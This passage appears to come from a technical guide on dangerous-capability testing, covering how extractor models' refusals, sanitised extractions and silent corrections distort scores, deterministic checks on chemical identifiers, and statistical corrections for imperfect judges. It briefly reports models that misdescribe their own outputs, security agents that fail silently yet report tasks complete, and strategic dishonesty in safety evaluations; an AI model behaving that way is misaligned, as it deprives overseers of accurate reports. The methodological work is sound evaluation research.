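Even when the provider reports a block clearly, later processing can lose that information. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a test that used Claude to grade answers to six safety questions. Claude refused to grade answers to two of them, whatever the answers said. The software averaged the remaining four grades, and the original report did not show that two were missing. The developers later added counts of graded items and of Claude's refusals.

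An empty field is harder to interpret. A good schema allows a blank when the answer contains no registry number, so a refusal can look like a faithful extraction. A separate status field with values for "not in the answer", "unclear" and "declined" helps. The extractor may still enter the wrong value, but it can now report a refusal. Campbell and colleagues warn of a similar problem with automated security agents, which may encounter a refusal, fail silently and report the task as complete.

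Sanitised extraction is the most damaging form of refusal because the output looks complete. "A stimulant, at a typical dose" is valid text and a fair summary, but it omits the name and quantity that the test was meant to assess. In a similar case, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) labels output as a refusal if it stays on a harmful topic but lacks the usable specifics. A pipeline can apply that rule only by comparing the extractor's output with the original answer. Trials on harmless text won't reveal the problem if the extractor sanitises only dangerous material.

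### How refusals bias the score

In an invented example, a tester has 100 answers, 40 of which contain the compound name the test looks for. The extractor refuses 20 of those 40 and 3 of the other 60. It makes no mistakes on the 77 answers it processes.

| How the tester treats refused answers | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what they contain (the true rate) | 40/100 | 40% |
| Leaves them out | 20/77 | 26% |
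| Scores them as failures | 20/100 | 20% |
| Assumes that all contain the name | 43/100 | 43% |

Leaving out the refused answers biases the sample unless the extractor refuses both groups equally often. Here it refuses 50% of the answers with the name and 5% of the rest. A gap this wide is realistic for some models. In the AfriGuard trial, Claude Fable 5 failed to grade 62.85% of the unsafe English items and 3.43% of the safe ones.

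A tester who doesn't know what the refused answers contain can still bound the true rate. It is 20% if none of the 23 refused answers contains the name and 43% if all of them do. More generally, if the extractor finds the item in a share *p* of all answers and refuses a share *r*, the true rate lies between *p* and *p + r*.

These limits hold only if the pipeline notices every refusal. Suppose 10 of the 20 refusals among the answers with the name were sanitised extractions, and the pipeline recorded them as answers without the name. The tester would count 13 refusals and calculate a range of 20% to 33%, which doesn't include the true rate of 40%.

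Refusals can also hide progress. A later model might give the name in 60 of 100 answers and add more detail, causing the extractor to refuse 45 of those 60 and 2 of the other 40. The true rate would have risen from 40% to 60%. The measured rate would rise only from 26% to 28% (15 of 53) if refused answers were left out, and would fall from 20% to 15% if refusals were scored as failures.

### How a missing value becomes a score

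Software often needs a number even when it has nothing to score, so programmers choose a default. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, for example, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model to refuse harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. A judge graded the model's responses from 1 to 5, and a formula converted the grades into a reward between 0 and 1. The reward defaulted to 0 if a response had no final answer.

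Full compliance with a harmful request and an unusable reply to a harmless one also earned 0, so the average reward can't distinguish bad answers from missing ones. The default makes sense in training because it encourages the model to finish. When measuring the safety of final answers, however, Latif and colleagues averaged only over responses that had one, reported the share that did, and did not count a missing answer as a successful refusal.

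If a pipeline gives a score of 0 whenever extraction fails, it counts an extractor's refusal as a failure by the model under test. This default produces the 20% figure in the example above. It would also cause trouble when the model under test gives no answer, which is different from a refusal by the extractor.

Defaults can also affect the refusal count. Weidener and colleagues had three language models classify each response and took the majority label. When all three disagreed, they used the most restrictive label, which raises the refusal count. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* keeps ambiguous responses in the total but counts them as neither compliance nor refusal, which lowers both rates. Either rule may suit its purpose, but readers need to know which one a paper used.

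### How programs miscount refusals

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". These phrases can also appear in replies that go on to complete the task, so many researchers use a second language model to read the whole reply, although that model also makes mistakes.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models survey questions about countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They searched the replies for refusal phrases and then had a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, judge the full text. The judge labelled 218,901 replies as refusals. Three people checked 500 of these, and at least two of them found a substantive answer in 136 (27.2%). Some of those 136 replies gave an estimate after a disclaimer that the model lacked survey data.

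The researchers also wrote a rule-based screen for such errors. It flagged 138 of the same 500 replies, and the human majority agreed with 123 of those flags. Across the whole collection, the screen flagged 79,818 replies, or 36.5%, as probably not refusals. That figure is an estimate, since about one flag in nine was wrong in the checked sample. The screen flagged only 27.6% of the sample, and the difference is too large to be chance, so the sample may not have been representative.

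The errors affected some models far more than others. Correcting the labels reduced the average gap between refusal rates on sensitive and harmless questions only from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points, but for one small Arabic model, which tended to give long, hedged replies, the gap fell from 20.5 to 1.9. If an extractor puts a safety warning before a complete list of fields, the same mistake could make the pipeline discard a good extraction.

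Judges also miss refusals. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that its judge often failed to recognise implicit ones. A model's own description of what it did is also unreliable. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes models that claimed to have made a text more proper when the new version was still harmful. Others said they couldn't help and then supplied different harmful content.

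Researchers define refusal differently. The first judge in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) labelled a reply as a refusal if it declined the request but gave general information on the topic. The researchers considered this an error and rewrote the judge's instructions. For an extractor, the original label would be right, because general information without the compound's name is a failed extraction.

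Refusals are easier to detect in extraction than in editing. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), some models refused to edit offensive social media posts, and a language model detected these refusals better than pattern matching did. It judged whether each output could itself be a post. An extractor's output has a much stricter format than a post, so ordinary software can check whether the fields are present and valid. Only empty or vague fields need closer reading.

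### What a tester can do about refusals

Testers should at least report refusals as missing data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* recommends recording the judge's refusal rate for each item, which would show whether the gaps are concentrated in the most sensitive questions. Reporting the limits as well takes almost no extra work. The range between them would be too narrow to matter at a refusal rate of 0.11%, but at 23% it could easily extend across the threshold for a safety decision, and the tester would need more information.

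Human readers can provide it. In the example, they would need to read only the 23 refused answers to recover the true rate of 40%. If they had time for only 10 of these, chosen at random, and found the name in 9, the tester could estimate the rate as 20% plus 0.9 × 23%, or about 41%, though a sample that small leaves considerable uncertainty. They should also read some of the processed answers to look for sanitised extractions.

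Reading hazardous answers is slow and expensive because it requires people with suitable expertise and clearance, and it may also be unpleasant. Azime and colleagues had models generate their unsafe prompts partly to reduce their annotators' exposure to such material, and offered them training, breaks and support.

A tester may be able to arrange authorised access to a language model that refuses less. Such a model can still read messy prose, and is probably the best option for large tests if the provider agrees. The agreement has to be with the provider because a model can't verify a claim of authorisation in a prompt. Campbell and colleagues found that stating authorisation did not reduce refusals. The tester also needs to control who can use the model, because a model that processes hazardous text freely may also write it freely.

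Some standard models already refuse very little, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the AfriGuard trial, but a low refusal rate doesn't make their labels accurate. Human reviewers in that trial agreed with more than 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, which still leaves room for many errors.

Refusal behaviour can also change between versions of a model. Weidener and colleagues measured how well models separated benign from potentially dangerous questions. Their score rises when a model refuses the dangerous questions and answers the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better at detecting dangerous questions. If a tester replaces the extractor with a newer version, an apparent change in the model under test may come from the new extractor's refusals. Running both extractor versions on the same stored answers would show whether it does.

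Testers can run small purpose-trained extractors on local computers, which avoids the provider's filter and keeps the hazardous text in-house. An extractor that only labels stretches of text can't write a refusal, although it can still miss an item. One that generates text may have inherited refusals from the model it was built on, so it needs the same checks as a large model. Training either kind requires examples of hazardous answers, which few organisations hold.

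Small models can also detect refusals. Azime and colleagues trained one that had an F1 score above 90% in both English and African languages, while an existing detector scored below 70%. The existing detector had not been trained on African languages and could process only 512 tokens, so it may have missed refusals that came late in a long reply.

Rule-based parsers never refuse, because they only match characters. A tester can run them on every answer, including those the language model refused. If rules found the compound name in 10 of the 23 refused answers in the example, the limits would narrow from 20–43% to 30–43%. Rules can also expose a hidden refusal. If a pattern finds a registry number in an answer for which the language model returned an empty field, someone should look at that answer.

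Rule-based parsers help least when an answer uses an unfamiliar name or refers back to "the second reagent", as many hazardous answers may. If the extractor refuses an answer and a parser finds nothing in it, that is only weak evidence that there is nothing to extract. Human readers with limited time should start with those answers.

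## How can deterministic tools confirm what a model extracted?

A tester can use a language model to read untidy prose without relying on it to write every identifier correctly. A *hybrid design* divides the work between the model and deterministic tools. Some of these tools find or copy text. Others are *deterministic checks*, which use a fixed computation or lookup to accept or reject an extracted item. Which errors remain depends largely on whether the model or a program writes the final string.

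### Four ways to divide the work

Rule-based parsers can run first, with the model handling only the cases they can't. Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid verifier of this kind on mathematics answers. In chemistry, a dictionary and a name parser could convert most compound names to structures, leaving only unfamiliar abbreviations for the model.

Rules can also find the candidates for a model to label. In an answer about caffeine tablets, a pattern would collect every dose, and the model would mark each one as current, withdrawn or irrelevant without writing the number itself.

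Alternatively, the model can find the items and write them out, and tools can then check them. This makes full use of the model's reading ability, but the model may write a wrong identifier, so the checks have to be good at catching such errors.

Finally, the model can point to a passage or a tool's output with a short quotation or a numbered tag, and a program can copy the text. In the kitchen experiment above, the model would link "the second reagent" to "vinegar" in the first sentence, and a program would copy that word. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2025) describes ChemEAGLE, which uses this design to extract chemical reactions from articles and patents.

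| Design | What writes the identifier | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first, model for the remainder | Rules, or the model where they fail | A rule returns a wrong item, and the model never reviews it |
| Rules find, model labels | A program | The rules miss an item |
| Model finds, tools check | The model | A wrong item passes every check |
| Model points, program copies | A program | The model points to the wrong place |

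A language model can also write the rules. Tseng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From IOCs to Regex*, had a model turn file paths, system settings and commands from threat reports into regular expressions. Their system validates each pattern and sends it back for revision if it is invalid, too broad or too narrow. Patterns that pass can run without the model. On average, the patterns matched 99.1% of the test strings, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

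### Six checks, in order

The first three checks in this table need no database, so a tester can run them on every item at almost no cost.

| Check | What the program does | What it catches | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | Searches the answer for the extracted string | Invented identifiers and silent corrections | A string from the wrong part of the answer |
| Format | Tests the pattern or parses the structure | Missing digits, unclosed rings | Any well-formed string |
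| Check digit | Recalculates the last digit | Most slips in a registry number | A real number for another substance |
| Record | Looks the identifier up | Numbers that nobody has assigned | A real number for another substance |
| Agreement | Compares what the name, number and structure stand for | A real number next to the wrong name | A name and number that agree but are both wrong |
| Quantity | Tests units, limits and arithmetic | Impossible values, many unit errors | A plausible wrong value |

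Only the string check directly tests the extractor's copying. It has to match whole strings, because "20" also occurs inside "200". It may ignore a line break or an unusual hyphen if it records the difference. For number words, the program first finds "two hundred milligrams" in the answer, and then a fixed rule converts the phrase to 200 mg.

Asking for a longer quotation makes the string check stricter. When ChemEAGLE's model reads reaction conditions from an article's text, it must support each one with an exact quotation of 5 to 40 words. A program discards the condition if the quotation isn't in the cited passage. However, a quotation that is in the passage may not support the extracted item. For example, "Do not take the 100 mg tablet" contains a dose, but the writer advises against it.

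A format check catches only malformed strings. In one of the ChemEAGLE tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote structure strings for six reaction products, but chemistry software couldn't read any of them because each opened a ring without closing it. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent with access to chemistry tools, wrote six readable strings for the same products, but three had the wrong spatial arrangement at one atom, which a format check can't detect.

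The quantity check needs both hard and soft limits. No temperature can be below −273.15 °C, so a program can mark −300 °C as impossible. A 200-gram caffeine tablet is absurd but physically possible, so the program should flag it for a person. Narrow limits would also flag correct but unusual values, such as water boiling at 95 °C in Denver.

Arithmetic can expose errors that limits miss. One mole of caffeine weighs 194.19 grams, so 0.01 mole weighs about 1.94 grams. If an answer equates 0.01 mole with 19.4 grams, a program can report the tenfold discrepancy, even though each figure looks reasonable on its own.

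### A wrong number that only the name exposes

Suppose an answer gives caffeine's registry number as 58-58-2 instead of 58-08-2. A faithful extractor copies the mistake, so the string check passes. The wrong number also has the right format, and its check digit happens to be valid.

The number also belongs to a real substance. Fisher Scientific's laboratory supply catalogue page, *CAS RN 58-58-2*, lists it as puromycin dihydrochloride, a salt of an antibiotic. *PUROMYCIN DIHYDROCHLORIDE*, a page in the ChemicalBook directory of chemical products, gives the same number and attributes it to the US Environmental Protection Agency's Substance Registry System. A lookup that checks only whether the number exists will therefore accept it.

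Software has to compare the number with the name to detect the error. It finds the chemical structure for each and calculates that structure's *InChIKey*, a 27-character code. The first 14 characters represent the atoms and how they connect, and the rest cover details such as the atoms' arrangement in space.

| Item in the answer | Substance | First part of the InChIKey |
|---|---|---|
| caffeine | Caffeine | RYYVLZVUVIJVGH |
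| 58-08-2 | Caffeine | RYYVLZVUVIJVGH |
| 58-58-2 | Puromycin dihydrochloride | MKSVFGKWZLUTTO |

The comparison shows that "caffeine" and 58-58-2 conflict, but not which of them is wrong. If the answer had given only the number, the grader would have had nothing to compare it with. A schema should therefore have fields for every name and identifier in the answer, even if the grader needs only one.

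The code also lets software match the many structure strings that one molecule can have. Fisher Scientific's *CAS RN 58-08-2* writes caffeine as `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C)C(=O)N2C`, while ChemicalBook's *Caffeine* writes it as `[n]1(c2c(nc1)N(C(=O)N(C2=O)C)C)C`. The strings look unrelated, but both pages give the same InChIKey. Software can compare the keys reliably, whereas the models tested on ChemIDBench often accepted a wrong name for a structure.

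An exact comparison can also raise false alarms. For puromycin dihydrochloride, Fisher Scientific and ChemicalBook list InChIKeys that share the first 14 characters but differ after that, partly because Fisher's comes from a non-standard version of the code. Comparing only the first part avoids this false alarm but would also treat mirror-image molecules as identical. Either comparison would also flag a hydrate mismatch, such as an answer that says "caffeine" but gives the number for caffeine monohydrate, which a grader might consider a minor slip. The program should report what differs and let the grader decide whether it matters.

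The comparison is most useful for catching a real CAS number that belongs to the wrong substance, such as theophylline's 58-55-9 in place of caffeine's, because the check digit already catches most single-digit errors.

### Did the extractor make the mistake, or did the answer?

A wrong number in the output may come from either the extractor or the model under test. The string check distinguishes the two. In each row of this table, the answer also names caffeine.

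| Number in the answer | Number in the output | In the answer? | Right for caffeine? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58-08-2 | 58-08-2 | Yes | Yes | Faithful copy of a right answer |
| 58-58-2 | 58-58-2 | Yes | No | Faithful copy of a wrong answer |
| 58-58-2 | 58-08-2 | No | Yes | Silent correction |
| 58-08-2 | 58-58-2 | No | No | Extractor's error |

Without the string check, the pipeline would accept the silent correction and reject the faithful copy of a wrong answer. That may be fine for building an accurate database, but in a capability test the wrong number is evidence about the model being tested.

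An item that fails the string check should go back to the extractor or to a person. An item that passes it but fails a later check should stay in the record with a note of the failure. If the program deletes 58-58-2 instead, the grader will see a blank field and may conclude that the model gave no number. Giving no number is a different finding from giving one that fails a check, and the difference matters especially if the tester wants to know how often the model misleads its users.

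Automatic retries can cause silent corrections. Many pipelines return an error message to the language model and have it try again. If the error is a wrong check digit in a registry number, the model will probably replace the number with one that passes, and for caffeine it may well produce the right one from its training data. Retry messages should therefore mention only that the string isn't in the answer or that the output doesn't fit the schema.

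ChemEAGLE has a useful rule for when an article's drawing of a compound disagrees with the structure the system has registered for that compound's label. It keeps the drawn structure and records the conflict. But it also automatically repairs some chemical errors, such as missing charges, so a tester who adopted such software would need to turn those repairs off or log each one.

### LANCE: rules find and a model labels

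Threat reports contain web addresses, domain names, IP addresses and file hashes that defenders can use to detect an attack. Security analysts call these *indicators of compromise*. The reports also contain many harmless strings of the same form, such as the web address of the company that wrote the report.

Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Reliable Indicators*, first measured how well patterns alone could distinguish indicators of compromise from other strings. Two analysts found 517 indicators in ten reports. IoC Searcher, a rule-based tool, missed nine of them and returned 126 strings that were not indicators. Its recall was therefore about 98% and its precision about 80%. The false matches included github.com and the file name "do.zip", which has the form of a domain name.

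They also examined AlienVault, a platform where security teams share indicators. It listed 64 wrong items for the ten reports and missed 67 right ones. Most of the wrong items did not appear in the reports. Some were alternative hashes, where a report gave one type of hash for a file and the platform supplied another. These may be correct and useful to a defender, but a string check would reject them because they are not in the report.

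Froudakis and colleagues then built LANCE, which uses IoC Searcher to find the candidates and a language model to label them. LANCE splits a report into overlapping segments of about 8,000 characters and gives OpenAI's GPT-4o each segment with a list of the candidates in it. GPT-4o labels each candidate as an indicator or not and explains why. Some candidates receive several labels because the segments overlap, so LANCE chooses the final label by vote.

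The main test used 50 reports with 1,774 distinct candidates. Five doctoral students in cybersecurity and a more experienced analyst provided the reference labels. LANCE had an F1 score of 97.6%. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to extract all the indicators of each type, it scored 66.9% overall and 34.3% on web addresses.

The 97.6% figure doesn't account for indicators that IoC Searcher's patterns missed, because the analysts labelled only the candidates it had found. The earlier test suggests that such omissions are rare for these strings, but they would be much more common for compound names or doses written in words. The analysts could also see LANCE's labels for half of the reports, which may have influenced the reference labels. On the other half, LANCE did about as well as the students.

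Its lowest result was a recall of 86.8% on domain names. Many of the disagreements concerned legitimate websites that attackers had taken over, which an analyst might reasonably label either way. Labels for hazardous answers would have similar borderline cases. If an answer describes one method and then recommends another, the prompt has to specify whether the first counts as "withdrawn" or "current".

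The analysts also spent 43% less time on each report when they could see LANCE's labels and explanations, and their own labels were more accurate. They labeled one set of reports without LANCE and then a different set with it, so practice may account for part of the time saved.

This design also lets software detect when the model skips a candidate. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Google's Gemma 3, Gemma left 102 candidates (11.1%) unlabeled. A program could count them because the patterns had already produced the full list. If Gemma had compiled the list itself, the omissions would have gone unnoticed.

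### ChemEAGLE: a model points and programs copy

ChemEAGLE mainly reads reaction graphics, which combine drawn molecules with tables, labels and footnotes. The paper dates from 2025, but a later version includes data from 2026 and tests recent models.

Recognition software first finds each drawn molecule and converts it to a list of atoms and bonds. A program then outlines each molecule in the image and puts a number beside it. The language model refers to the molecules by these numbers. If it identifies molecule 5 as the product labelled 3a, for example, a program copies the structure of molecule 5 from the recognition software's output.

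The model can also correct a misread label, but it must identify the atom, repeat the software's current reading and give the replacement. A program rejects the correction if the atom doesn't exist or the repeated reading doesn't match the software's. Otherwise, it tests whether the edited molecule is chemically possible. A text extractor could likewise repeat the answer's original string whenever it proposes a change, so that the tester has a record of both versions.

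Chen and colleagues tested the system on 424 graphics containing 3,613 reactions. Four chemists independently annotated every graphic and agreed closely. A reaction counted as correct only if all its reactants, products and other drawn structures were exactly right. The table lists results for finding a reaction separately from results for writing it correctly. The first row is for ChemEAGLE with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The two agents could use all of ChemEAGLE's tools.

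| System | Reactions found | Share of those written exactly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemEAGLE | 97% | 85% | 82.2% |
| Claude Code, with tools | 89% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Codex, with tools | 86% | 36% | Below 47.7% |
| Seven language models alone | Up to 89% | At most 31% | At most 27.8% |

Without tools, the models were good at finding reactions but poor at writing structures. Giving agents the right tools helped, but the agents often changed what the tools returned. Fewer than 60% of the reactants and products in the agents' output matched a tool's output, and the agents had written or edited 71% to 79% of the incorrect ones themselves.

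In ChemEAGLE, the model copied 97% to 98% of the reactants and products from the tools' output. Between 91% and 98% of these copies were correct, compared with 70% to 82% of the molecules the model wrote itself. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of copying, because the model tends to write a structure when the tools haven't supplied one, and those cases may be harder.

The numbered tags account for only part of ChemEAGLE's lead. When the researchers replaced them with a text list of identifiers and positions, F1 fell from 82.2% to 79.0% with Gemini and by 6.9 and 8.2 points with two other models. Without the tags, the model more often used a molecule from the wrong reaction. Turning off the system's two language-model reviewers reduced F1 to 77.1%.

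A final model call assembles the records and writes the structures out again, and it may not copy them exactly. A program then compares them with the tools' output and flags any that don't match. In one example, the records had the right structure for a catalyst, but in the accompanying text the model had paired the catalyst's name with a different molecule made of the same atoms.

For compounds that appear only by name, ChemEAGLE uses rules first. It checks a list of abbreviations for common reagents and solvents, then searches the PubChem database, then tries OPSIN, a name parser. A language model proposes a structure for any name that remains, and the program accepts the proposal if RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, can read it.

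In an audit of 1,724 occurrences of names, the rules found the right structure for 87.5%, even without the abbreviation list. They found nothing for 10.6%, mostly shorthand for reagents. For the remaining 1.9%, they gave a different structure from the reference, and the researchers attributed the differences to errors in the reference.

In a separate test of the language-model step on 41 difficult names, Gemini got ten wrong, an accuracy of 75.6%. For each of the seven models tested, at least 90.2% of the proposed structures were valid, so RDKit could have rejected at most four of Gemini's. At least six wrong structures would therefore have passed.

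### Using confidence scores to direct human review

About 18% of the reactions in ChemEAGLE's output were wrong. To help people find them, Chen and colleagues trained a program to estimate the probability that each reaction is right. The estimate is based on signs of error, such as unresolved placeholders, unbalanced charges and structures that match no tool's output, along with a language model's answers to fixed questions about the graphic.

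These probabilities were *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the reactions with a score near 0.8 were right. On average, the scores differed from the observed accuracy by about 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for the language model's self-reported confidence. Reviewing the 20% of reactions with the lowest scores would find 68% of the errors, compared with about 20% for a random sample of the same size.

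Four chemists then measured how long the review takes.

| Method | Time per graphic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate from scratch | 34 minutes | 98.4% |
| Review every reaction | 11 minutes | 99.4% |
| Review only scores below 0.85 | 4 minutes | 96.6% |

The last method covered 35% of the reactions. The chemists reviewed the system's output before they annotated from scratch, so practice should have helped them more with annotating from scratch, the slower method. But they appear to be the same four chemists who annotated the benchmark, so other reviewers might be less accurate.

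The researchers trained the scoring program on the benchmark's graphics, but never scored a graphic with a version trained on that same graphic. A tester would have to train and calibrate a new version on hazardous answers that experts had checked. Scores that work well on journal articles may be too high or too low on answers in a different style.

### How much of this carries over to plain text?

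Most hazardous answers contain text without drawings, so ChemEAGLE's results on text are more relevant than its main score. One test was to extract every chemical name from 3,000 article abstracts, and another was to extract 111 reactions described in 33 paragraphs. The table gives F1 scores.

| Task | ChemEAGLE | Best specialist model | Four language models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | 95.7% | 87.6% | 91.3–94.4% |
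| Reactions in paragraphs | 95.9% | 91.2% | 87.9–92.4% |

ChemEAGLE led the best language model by only 1.3 and 3.5 points, compared with more than 50 points on graphics. Copying from tools helps most when the model would otherwise have to write a structure from a picture. When a compound name appears in plain text, the model only has to copy a few words. The second test is also small, so a few reactions could change the gap noticeably.

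Whole articles are harder. ChemEAGLE recovered 73.6% of the 258 reactions that appeared only in the text of 19 articles. The model had to quote the passage for each reaction, while the structures came from the article's labelled compounds or from OPSIN. This task is closer to extraction from a long hazardous answer, because the name, label and conditions may be in different places.

### What the checks can't confirm

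A valid but wrong item can pass every check. ChemEAGLE gave a confidence score below 0.85 to 99% of the reactions with an unresolved placeholder, but to only 86% of those with a misread structure, which is harder to detect because it usually looks like an ordinary molecule. In a typed answer, a dose copied from the wrong sentence is similarly hard to detect because the number is plausible and appears in the text.

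Omissions are even harder to catch, because these checks test only what the extractor returns. A missed dose, for example, never reaches the quantity check. Running a pattern over the same answer, as with refusals, can find missed registry numbers but not phrases such as "half a tablet", so someone should also read a sample of complete answers.

New items may not be in any database. VirusTotal, a service that collects security companies' verdicts on files and addresses, had no record of about 16% of the candidates in the LANCE study. A pipeline that treated a missing record as proof of an error would have rejected all of them, so pipelines should record "not found" separately from "wrong". OPSIN may still parse a new compound's name, and RDKit can test whether the structure is chemically possible, but neither can show that anyone has made the compound.

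Database records can also conflict or contain errors. Fisher Scientific links two listings of puromycin dihydrochloride to different PubChem records, so a program that compared only the record numbers would report a mismatch even though the substance is the same. When a lookup fails, the tester should save the database's response so a person can find out why.

Each query to a public database sends a compound name, file hash or address to an outside operator, and a long series of queries could show which hazards the tester is investigating and what the model under test produced. A local copy of the database avoids this. ChemEAGLE has an offline mode that resolves names with its abbreviation list, stored results, a formula parser and a local copy of OPSIN. This mode will resolve fewer names than the online version, and a local database goes out of date. But a fixed copy lets the tester repeat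 the analysis and get the same result, even if the public database has changed since the first run.

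## How do extraction errors change the measured capability?

Checks and human review catch many extraction errors, but the rest affect the score. Some raise it and others lower it, and they rarely cancel out. A tester who knows how often an extractor makes each kind of error can use simple arithmetic to work out how far off the score is, and sometimes to recover the true score.

### From single answers to a reported rate

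Suppose a test reports the share of answers that contain a correct item, such as caffeine's registry number, and scores each whole answer as a yes or a no. The extractor's *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of answers with the correct item that the pipeline credits using this extractor. Its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of answers without the correct item that the pipeline does not credit.

An answer that gives 58-80-2 instead of 58-08-2 lacks the correct item, so an extractor that silently corrects the number or supplies the right one from memory lowers specificity. Missing the right number when the answer contains it, or replacing it with an invented one, lowers sensitivity.

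If *p* is the true share of answers that contain the correct item, then:

observed rate = Se·*p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)

The first part is deserved credit and the second is false credit. Take a true rate of 30% and two invented extractors, a strict parser (Se 0.80, Sp 0.98) and a lenient language model (Se 0.95, Sp 0.90):

- Strict parser: 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 25.4%
- Lenient model: 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 35.5%

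The two reports differ by ten points on the same answers. The error also changes with the true rate.

| True rate | Strict parser reports | Lenient model reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 25.4% | 35.5% |
| 60% | 48.8% | 61.0% |
| 90% | 72.2% | 86.5% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that any imperfect judge of this kind overstates low rates and understates high ones. Overstatement changes to understatement at a true rate of (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is about 9% for the strict parser and 67% for the lenient model.

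False credit matters most when correct answers are rare. At a true rate of 5%, two-thirds of the answers that the lenient extractor credits are wrongly credited, compared with a fifth at a true rate of 30%. The extractor's precision therefore changes with the model under test even if its error rates stay the same, so precision measured on one model is a poor guide to precision on another.

### Recovering the true rate

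Solving the formula for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*p* = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the strict parser, this is (0.254 − 0.02)/0.78, or 30%. For the lenient model, it is (0.355 − 0.10)/0.85, also 30%.

The denominator is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect extractor and 0 for one that credits right and wrong answers equally often. When *J* is 0, the score contains no information about the true rate, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, and the formula divides by zero. A small *J* also makes the estimate unreliable. At 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by ten.

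A tester also has to estimate Se and Sp from a sample of human-labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the parser found the item in 16 of 20 labelled answers that contained it. The estimated sensitivity would be 0.80, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.92. The corrected rate would be 42% at the low end of that range and 26% at the high end.

Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate. With *o* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of test answers, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the labelled answers with and without the item, it is:

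[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *p*²·Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / *J*²

For the lenient model with 1,000 test answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% interval is roughly 30% ± 6 points. An ordinary interval around the raw score, from 32.5% to 38.5%, is narrower but excludes the true rate.

Even an unlimited number of test answers would leave an uncertainty of ±5 points here, because most of it comes from the specificity. It would be better to label more answers, with about three that lack the item for every one that contains it. For the strict parser, the best split is close to even. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot of about ten answers of each kind and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labelling.

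*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether items from different reviewers were similar, across 65,704 pairs. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94. The researchers recalculated the result 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates, so their intervals include uncertainty from both. They still had to assume that the error rates were the same across all pairs.

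### When one correction doesn't fit two models

Assuming that a parser's error rates stay the same across models is risky in capability testing, because models differ in style. Suppose an older model has a true rate of 30% and the strict parser reports 25.4%. A newer model has a true rate of 45% but writes more freely, so the parser's sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.50, while its false-positive rate stays at 0.02. The parser then reports 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.02 × 0.55, or 23.6%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 27.7%. Both the raw and corrected scores fall, although the true rate rose by half.

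Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data. Two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Gemma 3's lead, in points | 95% interval |
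|---|---|---|
| Raw judgements | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate for each | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one correction for both models made the error much worse. Mistral's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single value could be right for both. Separate corrections removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

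For each model, PPI++ starts with the share of answers that people marked correct in a labelled sample. It then adjusts that share by the difference between the share the judge marks correct among all the answers and among the labelled ones, giving this difference less weight when the judge is poor. Here the estimate put the right model ahead but made its lead three times too large.

Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check clearly showed a difference in biology but not in mathematics, where a shared correction with the same judge still turned Gemma's lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9. Judging correctness is harder than copying a registry number, so an extractor should have a higher *J* than these judges did. But the strict parser example shows that a good *J* on one model doesn't make the comparison with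 another reliable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another estimator, which allows error rates to vary between groups of answers. It could help if the tester can label enough answers in each group.

### Auditing an extractor

To estimate the error rates, a tester should draw a random sample of real answers from each model under test. Two people independently read each answer and record its items, without seeing the extractor's output. A third person settles any disagreements.

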